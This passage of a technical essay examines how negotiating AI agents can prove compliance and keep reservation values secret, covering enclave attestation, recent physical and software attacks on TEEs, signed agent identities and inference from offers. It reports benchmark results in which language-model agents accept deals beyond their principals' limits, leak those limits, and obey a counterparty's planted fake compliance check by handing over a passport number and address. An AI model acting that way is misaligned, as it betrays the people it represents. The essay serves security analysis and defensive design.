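ω ≤ k × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ × C.

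The paper gives this formula, but the inequality printed before it uses pᵏ as the chance of detection. That would mean the colluders are caught only if every breach is detected, and the formula doesn't follow from it.

The result depends heavily on p:

| Providers that must collude (k) | Largest protected secret if p = 0.5 | Largest protected secret if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × C | 0.01 × C |
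| 3 | 21 × C | 0.09 × C |
| 10 | 10,230 × C | 1.06 × C |

Three providers can protect a secret worth 21 times the penalty if half of all breaches are detected, but only one worth less than a tenth of the penalty if one in a hundred is detected. At that lower detection rate, it takes ten providers to protect a secret worth about as much as the penalty.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that large cloud companies could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They assume that three of five providers would have to collude to steal it, and that a single breach has only a 0.5% chance of being detected. But they also assume that a conspiracy of three is as likely to be detected as nine separate breaches, and that getting caught costs each provider $7.5 billion, its entire future profit from confidential computing. If each provider's breach is instead detected independently, the estimate falls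 to about $340 million. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

Both figures are far more than almost any single reservation value is worth. However, if a provider hosts a million negotiations, a successful break-in could expose many reservation values. The penalty is also much smaller if the host isn't a large company. A seller that runs the enclave on its own machine might risk only a lawsuit.

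Splitting the secret is also harder than it looks from the formula. A language-model agent bargaining with a limit of 80 needs the whole number in one place, unless the enclaves run the model jointly through multiparty computation, which adds delay and a great deal of network traffic. For an ordinary agent, k is therefore 1 during the session, and the formula's result depends only on p and C.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

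In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves. All three require physical access to the machine and use a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Affected products | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | keys for signing attestation reports |
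| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | under €50 | access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Intel keys for signing attestation reports, and other secret keys from an AMD enclave |

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognize repetitions. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers avoided this, but they protected at most 512 megabytes, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel has indicated a software update can't fix the encryption in existing processors.

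Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used tweezers and a soldering iron to build theirs from second-hand parts, so a hobbyist could afford the attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives an attack time of about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 minutes for WireTap, though a news report on TEE.fail gives three minutes.

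A stolen signing key does more damage than a single stolen secret. Anyone who has one can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code unprotected, the WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with a nonsensical fingerprint, and it still passed Intel's check at the highest trust level. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran AI programs without protection.

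A seller who owned the machine could use such a key to learn the buyer's secret or to fake compliance with the agreed rules. It could show the buyer a forged report, receive the 80 in an unprotected program, and hold out for 79. It could also claim that its agent followed the agreed program when the seller was typing the offers by hand.

The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel says that this form of memory encryption was never meant to stop people with physical access, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalog of security flaws. Intel maintains that position for newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise said it had no plans for countermeasures. However, some newer Intel processors offer an additional protection mode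 that helps against attacks like Battering RAM.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves should protect against. *AMD SEV-SNP* sides with the manufacturers and holds that the attacks confirm why protection against physical access was never promised. If the machine belongs to the counterparty in a negotiation, the person with physical access is the one the enclave is supposed to keep out, so the manufacturer's disclaimer excludes the protection the negotiation needs.

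### Why a silent attack is worse

The formula for the largest protected secret assumes that breaches are sometimes discovered. Stephenson and colleagues expected that tampering might leave traces in a machine's logs. But KU Leuven, where several of the Battering RAM researchers work, says that someone with access to a server's motherboard can carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Chuang and colleagues likewise found that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, a system for processing Ethereum transactions, could trade ahead of its users undetected, much as ITG's secret desk did to customers of its dark pool.

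If nobody can detect an attack on a machine in the seller's own office, p is close to zero. If each point of price is worth $1,000, a seller who learns the buyer's limit could raise the price from 70 to almost 80 and gain nearly $10,000. With p at 0.5, a penalty of $10,000 would deter the seller. With p at 0.01, the penalty would have to be $990,000, which hardly any contract between a buyer and a seller could enforce.

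The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack that leaves no trace would produce little evidence.

### Keeping the machine in neutral hands

The most practical reply is to keep both parties away from the hardware. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat, and suggests cloud companies because they tightly control access to their data centers. An attacker would have to get the equipment past guards and biometric locks, install it on a running server and come back for the data. Several people would probably notice, so p is much higher than in a private office.

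This brings back a neutral party, the cloud company, but its job is easier than an escrow auditor's. It only has to keep people from tampering with its servers, and doesn't have to judge anyone's statements or keep secret a number it has read. Its future business also depends on its reputation, so C is large.

The buyer still has to know that the machine is in the data center. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how someone could download the firmware Google publishes for its cloud, run it on a machine in a basement, and get a TDX report that looks like Google's. According to the post, Microsoft's cloud signs a statement that a machine belongs to Microsoft, but Google's cloud did not yet do the same for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Amazon's Nitro system also signs such a statement, but it doesn't encrypt memory, so users have to trust Amazon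 completely.

Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, proposes a simple solution. Every processor has a unique number. An organization, such as a cloud company or a bank, signs a certificate for the number of each processor it owns, and the buyer checks that the number in the attestation report matches the certificate. A seller who combined a report from its own machine with a certificate for one of Google's processors would fail this test. So would a seller with a stolen signing key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one processor.

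The check adds about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai tested the prototype on machines rented from Google and Microsoft. It also works with AMD's system and, in a simulation, with a design from the chip company Arm. Intel has developed a similar certificate of ownership for its own processors, and Sakurai reports that Intel now ships it. An older approach uses a separate security chip, but reading it takes about half a second, and it could have weaknesses of its own.

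Such a certificate is only as trustworthy as the organization that signs it. It doesn't rule out a dishonest technician, or a government that orders the cloud company to cooperate and forbids it to tell the customer. This risk is acceptable for most private deals, but a company bargaining with a foreign government should be careful about which country hosts the enclave.

### Attacks that need no physical access

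Physical security doesn't protect an enclave that can be broken through software alone. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that this is possible on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker with full control of the host's software can extract the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys, then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, so checking that the firmware is up to date doesn't prevent the attack.

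Shen and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026. AMD acknowledged the first part and issued a security notice about it. The attack matters for negotiations because a cloud company's administrators often have the control it requires, and they wouldn't need physical access to the machine. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan processors, so a buyer can reduce the risk by refusing to send its limit to a machine that uses one.

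Earlier enclaves had software flaws too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ÆPIC Leak, which also let attackers steal secrets and forge reports without touching the hardware. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, unlike the weakness in memory encryption. But an update can't protect a secret that has already leaked, such as a strategy the buyer planned to use for years.

### Several vendors at once

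The two sides could also avoid relying on a single manufacturer or cloud company. For example, they could run the same session on an Intel machine at one company and an AMD machine at another, and accept the result only if it matches on both. An attacker would then have to breach both machines to forge a result.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that this makes cheating harder but leaks easier, because every additional machine holds the secret. If three machines each have an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance that all three are breached, and so could agree on a false result, is one in a million. But the chance that at least one leaks the buyer's 80 is about 3%.

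The machines also have to produce identical text, which would again require an integer version of the model. The parties could instead run the agents in one enclave and use the others only to check simple rules, such as whether the final price is within both limits. Splitting each limit into random parts would hide it from any single checking machine, and comparing two numbers is a small enough task for multiparty computation. The enclave that runs the agents would still hold both limits, so choosing its host remains the most important decision.

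## Does the certificate cover the right rule and the right agent?

A valid auditor's certificate, zero-knowledge proof or attestation report can still be of little use to the seller. The certified rule may leave out what the seller cares about, or the offers may come from a different agent than the one that passed the test.

### Finding a statement to prove

Canetti and colleagues point out that in many possible applications of zero-knowledge proofs, it is unclear exactly which formal statement to prove. This matters because the verifier learns nothing beyond that statement. They consider their own subject, selling mechanisms, an exception because economists broadly agree that nobody should lose by taking part and that honest reporting should be everyone's best strategy.

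Neither property helps much with haggling. The first holds without proof because either side can walk away, and the second doesn't apply because nobody expects a haggler to report its limit honestly. So the buyer and seller have to decide for themselves what the certificate should prove, and they may ask for too little.

An extension of the same work to employment contracts shows how that could happen. An employer could prove to a worker that a hidden contract pays a fixed share of the net revenue, and that the expected wage makes up for the worker's effort, without ever revealing the share. Canetti and colleagues mention that an employer could use this to hire several people without letting them compare terms. A worker who asked only for those two proofs might never find out that a colleague has twice the share.

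### The forklift that was an elephant

Stephenson and colleagues turn this into a general objection to proofs of selected properties. Suppose a buyer wants a forklift, and the seller proves that its product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little gasoline. The buyer pays and receives an elephant. The proof was correct, but the buyer hadn't thought to ask whether the product needs 40 gallons of water a day or suffers when neglected.

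The buyer could ask more questions, but each one requires another proof, and each answer reveals something about the product. Even a single answer can help a rival. During the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have saved other countries from pursuing dead ends. Stephenson and colleagues therefore prefer to let the buyer's agent see the product inside an enclave, where it can tell what the product is and so knows what to ask.

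The objection is weaker for a negotiating policy than for an invention. The seller receives the buyer's money, not the buyer's policy, so most of what the policy contains doesn't affect them. Sellers also have similar worries in every deal, so a marketplace could write a standard list of rules and add to it whenever someone gets an unpleasant surprise, whereas every invention raises new questions.

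A buyer's agent could prove that all its offers are within its authority even though its owner doesn't intend to buy and only wants to find out how low the seller will go. Letting the seller's agent read the buyer's instructions inside an enclave might expose such a plan if the plan is in the instructions, but it wouldn't expose a habit that the model acquired in training.

### Which of the four constraints fit a formula

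Each of the four constraints from the beginning has a part that a program can check and a part that somebody has to judge.

| Constraint | What a formula can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Offers within the agent's authority | The price is within the current limit, or the principal has signed an approval for it | Whether the authority covers an unusual term, such as a ten-year service contract |
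| Fixed acceptance rule | The agent accepts any price at or below the committed threshold | Whether 74 with delivery in six months is as good as 74 with delivery tomorrow |
| No use of personal data | The price stays the same whatever the listed data are | Which data belong on the list |
| No false factual statements | A quoted rival offer matches a signed offer | Whether a vague hint is misleading |

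Even the authority rule, which looks the simplest, requires more than a comparison with 80. In Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the principal sets two numbers. For our buyer, these might be 70 and 80, so the agent may accept up to 70 by itself but must ask before accepting anything between 70 and 80. In 30% of the situations, the principal also tightens the limit during the talks. Of the agreements that language models reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

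A proof can have the same flaw. If the buyer lowers its limit from 80 to 72, an offer of 75 still passes a check against the commitment to 80. The formula has to refer to the limit in force at the time of the offer, so the buyer needs to number its commitments and send the seller each new one.

For personal data, the hard part is listing every input that shouldn't affect the price. The formula is exact, but it covers only the listed inputs. A buyer who obtains a proof that its postcode didn't affect the price may not think to list its phone model or the time of day, either of which could hint at its income.

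Truthfulness is easy to check when the log contains the relevant fact. Liu compares the amount an agent asks its principal to approve with the amount the counterparty has offered. The two differed in up to 27% of episodes, depending on the model. Liu doesn't count a difference as a breach, because the agent may be asking for permission to make a counteroffer.

Rules also tend to need correction once people try them. After reading early test conversations, Liu narrowed two definitions that had flagged innocent behavior. One had counted an agent as revealing its limit when it only repeated a counterparty's offer that happened to equal the limit. These two changes and a third raised no model's success rate by more than 5.9 percentage points. A researcher can correct a definition and recalculate the results, but two parties who have committed to a rule can't change it for that deal. They should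 test it on transcripts of old negotiations before committing.

### Which rules agents break

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The budgets ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost, and at that lowest budget the only correct result was no deal.

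Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Sellers' agents sold below cost at rates from 0.31% to 7.91%. No buyer's agent overspent when its budget covered the retail price. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent paid $900.

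GPT-4o read each conversation to decide whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, so a few of the violations may be its errors. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But Liu found the same fault in newer models without using a language model as a judge. Fifteen of the 17 models accepted a deal beyond the principal's limit in 1% to 6% of episodes, and the other two did so in 13% and 26%.

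A seller therefore has good reason to ask for proof that the buyer's agent stays within its authority, and this proof is also the easiest to provide. When Liu put a simple program between one of the models and its binding actions, nearly all of that model's unauthorized agreements disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a weak agent costs its owner. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal regardless of which models took part. As the buyer, the strong model DeepSeek-R1 paid 14.13% less when GPT-3.5 was selling than when a copy of itself was. Across three weak sellers, the difference averaged about 9.5%. Weak buyers paid only 1% to 2% more than strong ones.

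The paper and Stanford HAI both describe the sellers' loss as a loss of profit, but the paper calculates it from the average payment. The percentage loss of profit must have been larger, because a seller's costs don't fall with the price. A seller who receives 86 instead of 100 for something that cost 80 loses 14% of the price but 70% of the profit.

None of the four constraints would have protected these sellers, because the stronger agent didn't have to break any of them to get a better price. A seller who demands a full set of certificates from the buyer's agent but negotiates with a weak model can expect to lose just as much.

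An agent may also breach its duties to its own principal, which the counterparty has no wish to prevent. SovereignNegotiation-Bench derives five such duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candor and diligence. The 17 models it tested reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of these involved a breach of at least one of the first three duties, ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Of the agreements with a breach, 29% still gave the principal a better price than its limit, so a principal who looked only at the price would have been satisfied.

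In many of the breaches, the agent leaked its principal's limit. With 16 of the 17 models, it did this more often than it accepted a deal beyond the limit. The program that stopped unauthorized agreements didn't stop the leaks, because it didn't check the messages. A counterparty benefits from these leaks, so it is unlikely to ask for a certificate that rules them out. If the counterparty writes the list of rules, the list will omit a very common failure, so the principal needs to have its own agent tested for confidentiality.

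These experiments don't show how often agents lie to the counterparty, although truthfulness is the constraint that depends most on judgment.

### From the certified files to the running agent

Suppose an auditor has correctly certified the files of the buyer's agent. The seller can rely on the certificate for a contract at 65 only if the agent is running those files, that agent wrote the messages, and the contract contains the terms agreed in them.

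The easiest way to break the connection between the certificate and the agent is to change the prompt. The buyer could load the certified model and filter, then add the sentence "Say that other sellers have offered less" to the prompt. Every offer would still be within the limit.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an identity card for agents that makes some substitutions harder. A central registry signs the card, which identifies the agent's developer, the fingerprint of its code, its human operator and the setting in which it runs. Someone who steals the operator's login still can't pass off other code as the developer's. But the registry compares the fingerprint when it issues the card, so the card doesn't show which prompt the operator loaded months later.

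The seller needs evidence from the session itself, because an attestation report doesn't cover a prompt that the buyer sends later. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a system that closes this gap by tying the user's exact prompt to the session before the agent reads any outside text. The agent can't change the prompt after that. For a negotiation, the auditor could sign a commitment to the prompt it tested, and the program in the enclave could be set to start only with that prompt. The buyer would load its reservation value of 80 separately, so the auditor wouldn't need to know it.

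Memory is harder to control, because the agent has to remember what the other side has offered. The program can start with a fixed memory and add only messages from the current negotiation. InterSAGE also keeps a signed log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would invalidate all the later ones.

A message that belongs in the agent's memory can still contain harmful instructions, so an agent may obey a counterparty even when its code, prompt and log are exactly as certified. In one of Liu's tests, the counterparty's message contained a fake compliance check that demanded the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Depending on the model, agents followed such planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. Zou and colleagues leave this problem outside their design, which secures an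 agent's identity and the limits of its authority but not its "cognitive correctness".

### From the running agent to its messages

The buyer could also run the certified agent but send messages written by a second, uncertified agent. The seller couldn't tell from the text which agent wrote them. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a language model may act differently each time it receives the same prompt, so its behavior can't be used to identify it.

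A secret signing key can tie the certificate to the agent that is negotiating. The certified program generates the key in the enclave, in the same way as the encryption keys described earlier, and signs every message with it. The seller ignores any message without a valid signature. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) points out that a copied certificate wouldn't help the second agent, which can't produce valid signatures without the key.

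InterSAGE describes how two agents could set up such a session. Each agent has a separate program, called a kernel, that holds its key and signs on its behalf without revealing the key to the agent.

1. The buyer's kernel looks up both agents' cards and checks with the registry that they are still valid.
2. It draws a random number that expires after 60 seconds, signs it and sends it to the seller's kernel, which checks the signature against the buyer's card.
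3. The seller's kernel does the same with a number of its own.
4. The kernels limit the session to actions that both cards permit. The responding agent can impose further restrictions, such as accepting only certain developers.
5. Each kernel issues a token for the session. The token belongs to one running copy of the agent and expires when that copy stops.

This outline needs more work before anyone relies on it. Each kernel signs only the number it drew itself, so the other side can't tell when the signature was made, and an attacker could present a signed number recorded in an earlier session. Each kernel should sign the other's number instead. The kernels also compute the session's shared secret from the numbers and signatures they have just exchanged, so anyone who can read the exchange can compute the secret too. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed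 proofs and performance tests to later publications.

They also assume that an attacker may take over the agent but can't access the kernel. This is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but in a negotiation the seller mainly suspects the buyer, who owns the machine the kernel runs on. InterSAGE lets the kernel keep the key in an ordinary protected file, in the operating system's password store or in an enclave. If the key is in a protected file, the buyer can copy it and give it to a second agent.

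Even if nobody can copy an agent's key, someone could use it to sign text the agent didn't write. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents that log in to online services, grades the protection of keys from 0 to 3. At level 2, the key is in secure hardware but the software around it isn't isolated, so a buyer could type a message and have the hardware sign it. Only level 3 also isolates the agent's code in an enclave and measures what is running there. A seller who wants to know that the certified agent wrote a message should require level 3.

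The certified program must not accept finished messages from outside. If the agent can call other models as tools, an uncertified model could write each reply and the certified one could pass it on. The auditor should check that the program signs only text its own model generated, and that none of the agent's tools can dictate a reply.

Keys also can't show that the buyer has no other agents. Before the certified agent begins, an uncertified one could approach the seller under another name and make low offers to find out the lowest price the seller will accept. InterSAGE's cards identify the human operator through a login such as Google's, so the seller could turn away a second agent with the same operator. A company with hundreds of employees could easily get around this by having a different employee operate each agent.

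### From the messages to the contract

After the agents agree on 65, the buyer's firm could send a contract for 60, or for 65 without the promised delivery date. The seller would notice the wrong price but could miss a changed clause in a long document.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) ties evidence to a single declared action. Before the action, independent parties check its preconditions. Each signs its finding together with the action's ID and an expiry date, so nobody can use the finding for another action or after that date. If the declared action were "buy this machine for 65, with delivery by June 1", the bank would sign that the buyer has the money, and the enclave would sign that the certified agent agreed to these terms. A contract with other terms would need new evidence.

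The buyer may also overrule its agent, as it did in the earlier example when it typed the offer of 65 by hand. A rule against this would make little sense, because compliance sometimes requires the buyer's approval. An agent that may accept up to 70 by itself, for example, may accept 75 only if it asks the buyer and the buyer agrees. The seller needs to know which decisions came from the agent and which from the buyer.

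The buyer could therefore sign its own decisions with a second key. Offers signed by the agent would carry all the guarantees of the certified policy. If the buyer signed instead, the seller would know that the buyer had personally approved the offer and that a person may have chosen the price for any reason.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a similar idea to control who may instruct an agent. Each instruction from the user carries a code computed from its content, the session, the time and a random number, using the user's secret key. The system rejects instructions that are more than five minutes old or that it has seen before. If a seller writes "your client has approved 95", the system doesn't accept this as an instruction from the user, because the seller can't produce the user's code.

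Only a system that shares the user's secret key can verify that code. To convince the seller as well, the buyer would need an ordinary digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

The buyer might also refuse to sign the contract after its agent has agreed. The two sides could prevent this by letting the program in the enclave sign as soon as the agents agree. Some principals will accept that for a $20 purchase but not for buying a factory. If the buyer keeps the final say, the seller should treat the agent's acceptance as a serious proposal, not a sale. In either case, the two principals can still change the terms later outside the enclave if both agree.

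### Can an agent make use of an attestation?

An agent has to recognize that it is in an enclave before it can speak openly there, but a language model's only information about its surroundings is its input.

Bottazzi and Park (2026, *Security awareness in LLM agents*) began to study this after an experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players form secret alliances. Language-model players formed fewer and weaker alliances when given a protected channel like the one Stephenson and colleagues proposed, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more and stronger ones.

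The main experiment tested whether the models understood the protection. In each run, a buyer asked about an invention that an agent was selling. The researchers tested ten models on ten inventions and ran each combination five times under each of four conditions, 2,000 runs in all. Another language model scored how much of the invention the agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
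|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

The bare claim increased disclosure by 47%, and a successful check added only another 5% on average, but the effect of the check varied widely between models. Seven revealed more after the successful check and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.569 to 0.163. After a failed check, all ten models revealed 40% to 99% less than they had on the bare claim.

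Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. To save time and money, they ran no agent in a real enclave and simulated attestation with a tool that reported success or failure, so a model that remained suspicious was right. A follow-up in a real enclave would need a way to score replies that nobody outside could read. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the ten models tested.

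Still, the results are a good reason not to let the model decide whether to release the secret, because the agents revealed a little even after a failed check. An ordinary program can instead check the attestation report before it releases the secret.

The program can't make a suspicious model speak openly after a successful check, so a principal should test whether a model will do so before choosing it. Openness matters most when the agent has something to show, such as an invention or the minutes of a board meeting. A buyer's agent that withholds its limit of 80 even inside a perfectly secure enclave may need a few more rounds to reach a price, but it can still get a good deal.

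## What can the other side still infer about a reservation value?

Suppose the buyer and the seller have agreed on the right rules, the certified agents write all the messages, and nobody bribes the auditor or breaks into the enclave. The seller still sees the result of the negotiation, which depends on the buyer's limit of 80.

Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues (2012) point out in *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* that secure multiparty computation reveals nothing beyond what the result implies, but the result may imply more than the parties are comfortable revealing. They note that in almost all earlier work, researchers took the computation as given and didn't consider whether it was safe to run.

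### Working backward from a price

If a program splits the difference between honest reports of 80 and 60, as a settlement escrow does, each side can work out the other's limit from its own report and the price of 70. This is true whether an auditor, a cryptographic protocol or an enclave computes the price.

Other pricing rules can be just as easy to reverse. Canetti and colleagues mention a seller that posts the price that maximizes its expected profit. Suppose buyers' limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller's floor is c. At a price of p, a fraction (100 − p)/100 of buyers would buy, and the seller would gain p − c from each. Its expected profit is highest when p is halfway between c and 100. A seller with a floor of 60 therefore asks 80, and a buyer who knows how the seller calculates its price can infer the floor.

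The program can blur the result by rounding it. If it rounds the midpoint to the nearest 10, a seller who reported 60 and sees a price of 70 can infer only that the buyer reported something from 70 to 89. But rounding makes some close deals fail. A buyer with a limit of 73 and a seller with a floor of 71 would get a rounded price of 70, which the seller can't accept.

### Measuring what the seller has learned

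To compare such rules, the parties need a measure of lost secrecy. *Bayesian privacy* (Eilat, Eliaz and Mu, 2021) proposes the relative entropy between the other side's beliefs about the limit before and after. This is the sum, over all possible limits, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. If the other side learns only that the limit lies in some range, the loss is log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave that range beforehand.

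Eilat and colleagues apply the measure to the messages that a customer sends to a company, but it works equally well for results. Suppose the seller initially thinks that all 101 whole-number limits from 0 to 100 are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the losses come out in bits:

| What the seller finds out | Limits still possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A deal is possible with a floor of 60 | 41 | 1.3 bits |
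| An offer of 65 is within the buyer's limit | 36 | 1.5 bits |
| The buyer accepts a take-it-or-leave-it price of 70 | 31 | 1.7 bits |
| The rounded midpoint is 70 | 20 | 2.3 bits |
| The exact midpoint is 70 | 1 | 6.7 bits |

A marketplace could cap this loss without learning anyone's limit. Eilat and colleagues study a company that offers products of different quality at different prices, where each customer's choice reveals a range for how much they care about quality. They prove that the loss stays below a cap if and only if each option attracts a large enough share of customers. For a cap of 2 bits, each option needs at least a quarter of them. A regulator can therefore check the cap by counting the customers who chose each option.

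By design, the measure doesn't account for how far apart the possible limits are, because nobody knows how someone will use the information later. This makes it less suitable for bargaining, where the use is obvious. Learning that the buyer's limit is a multiple of 10 gives the seller 3.2 bits of information but hardly helps. Learning that it is at least 79 gives only 2.2 bits, but the seller can then safely hold out for 79.

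### Seven questions are enough

A single answer from an overlap check reveals little, but a seller who can repeat the check with false floors can find any whole-number limit from 0 to 127 in seven attempts, because seven yes-or-no answers distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. For the buyer's 80, the search goes like this:

| Floor the seller enters | Is a deal possible? | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
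| 64 | yes | 64 to 127 |
| 96 | no | 64 to 95 |
| 80 | yes | 80 to 95 |
| 88 | no | 80 to 87 |
| 84 | no | 80 to 83 |
| 82 | no | 80 to 81 |
| 81 | no | 80 |

Every input is a valid number, so a proof that the seller followed the protocol doesn't prevent the search. At the speed reported in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, seven checks would take less than a second.

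The simplest remedy is to allow one check per deposit. The auditor or the enclave answers once and then deletes the buyer's limit. The rule must apply across all sellers, since one seller could otherwise ask its seven questions under seven names. A buyer who wants to approach ten sellers then needs ten deposits, and sellers who work together can still pool their answers.

Fees also discourage repeated checks. If each point of price is worth $1,000 and knowing the limit would raise the price from 70 to 80, the gain is $10,000, and seven checks at about $1,430 each would use it up. But an honest seller would pay the fee too. Making the first check free and charging more for each later one would be fairer, provided the marketplace can recognize a seller who comes back.

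Another remedy is to make the inputs binding, as in a settlement escrow. A seller who enters 64 and gets a yes has then sold at 72, the midpoint between 64 and the buyer's limit of 80, and can't continue the search. The seller must also be limited to a single attempt, because a no doesn't commit it to anything. Otherwise it could enter 100, then 99, and so on down to 80, where it would get its first yes and sell for the buyer's full limit.

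In *Knowledge inference for optimizing and enforcing secure computations*, Mardziel and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach. They estimate what the other side could already know and use that estimate to decide whether another computation is safe. A buyer's program could, for instance, refuse any question whose answer might leave fewer than 20 possible reservation values.

When deciding whether to refuse a query, the program must consider both possible answers, not only the true one. Suppose the seller has narrowed the limit to between 64 and 95 and now enters 90. A no would leave 26 possibilities and a yes only 6. If the program refused only when the true answer was yes, the refusal would reveal that the limit is at least 90.

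### Patterns in the offers

In an ordinary negotiation, the seller sees a series of offers and can infer more from them than from a single price. Suppose the buyer's agent offers 48, then 64, then 72. The increases were 16 and 8, so the seller guesses that they will keep halving, in which case the offers would approach 80 without passing it. The seller can work out the limit after the third offer, even though each offer came with a valid proof that it was within the limit.

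*Device-Native Autonomous Agents* acknowledges that large early concessions followed by smaller ones reveal a reservation price, and that a quick reply suggests the terms are acceptable. The system's privacy figures count only cryptographic leakage, so they exclude what the other side can infer from concessions and response times. The paper leaves two remedies to future work: randomizing concessions and adding random variation to response times.

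Some of these inferences are easier to prevent. The agent can hide differences in calculation time by sending every reply after the same delay, long enough for its slowest calculation. It can also plan its concessions without using the limit, for example by always raising its offer by 5. If the limit is stored only in a filter that blocks offers above it, the offers can't reflect the limit until the filter blocks one. The seller can still learn something about the limit when the agent stops raising its offers.

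Waiting can also reveal information about an agent's limit. In the model from *Bargaining with incomplete information*, the two sides gradually reveal their private information, and do so faster when they lose more by waiting. So an agent that needs the good by Friday can't protect its limit just by bargaining slowly.

### Why the reported limits are usually false

So far the buyer has reported its true limit, but no auditor, proof or enclave can check that it did.

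Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out how far two rational parties would depart from the truth. Both submit a sealed price and, as in a settlement escrow, trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. Each side knows its own limit and considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely for the other's. In the linear equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the prices are:

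- the buyer's bid = ⅔ × its limit + 8⅓
- the seller's ask = ⅔ × its floor + 25

The buyer's side is easy to check. If sellers follow their formula, their asks are spread evenly between 25 and 91⅔. A buyer who bids b then has a (b − 25)/66⅔ chance of a deal, and pays (3b + 25)/4 on average if there is one. With a limit of 80, the expected gain is

(b − 25)/66⅔ × [80 − (3b + 25)/4].

The buyer's expected gain is largest at b = 61⅔, where it is 15.1 points. An honest bid of 80 would make a deal more likely, but the buyer would pay more, and the expected gain would fall to 11.3.

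The buyer with a limit of 80 bids about 61.7, and the seller with a floor of 60 asks 65. The bid is below the ask, so there is no deal, although any price from 60 to 80 would have suited both. With these formulas, the two sides trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's floor by at least 25 points.

People seem to bargain much like this in laboratory experiments. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which each participant bargained for 50 rounds, and their bids and asks agreed well with the linear equilibrium. Language-model agents may behave differently, but a principal can itself apply the formula and give its agent the lower number.

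Misreporting doesn't keep the limit secret. In equilibrium, a higher limit always leads to a higher bid, so the other side can work out the limit from the bid. Suppose the buyer's limit is 90 and the seller's floor is 30. They bid 68.3 and 45 and trade at the midpoint, 56.7. The seller computes the buyer's bid from the price and its own bid, then subtracts 8⅓ and multiplies by 1.5 to get the buyer's limit of 90.

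### What even a perfect intermediary can't do

A better procedure might seem able to rescue the deal between 80 and 60. The agents could talk for hours in an enclave, or report to an auditor whom both trust completely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can fully solve the problem. They assume that the two limits are independent, that each can take any value in its range, that the ranges overlap, and that both sides care only about their average gain. No procedure then has all of these properties:

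- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Each side's strategy is its best reply to the other's.
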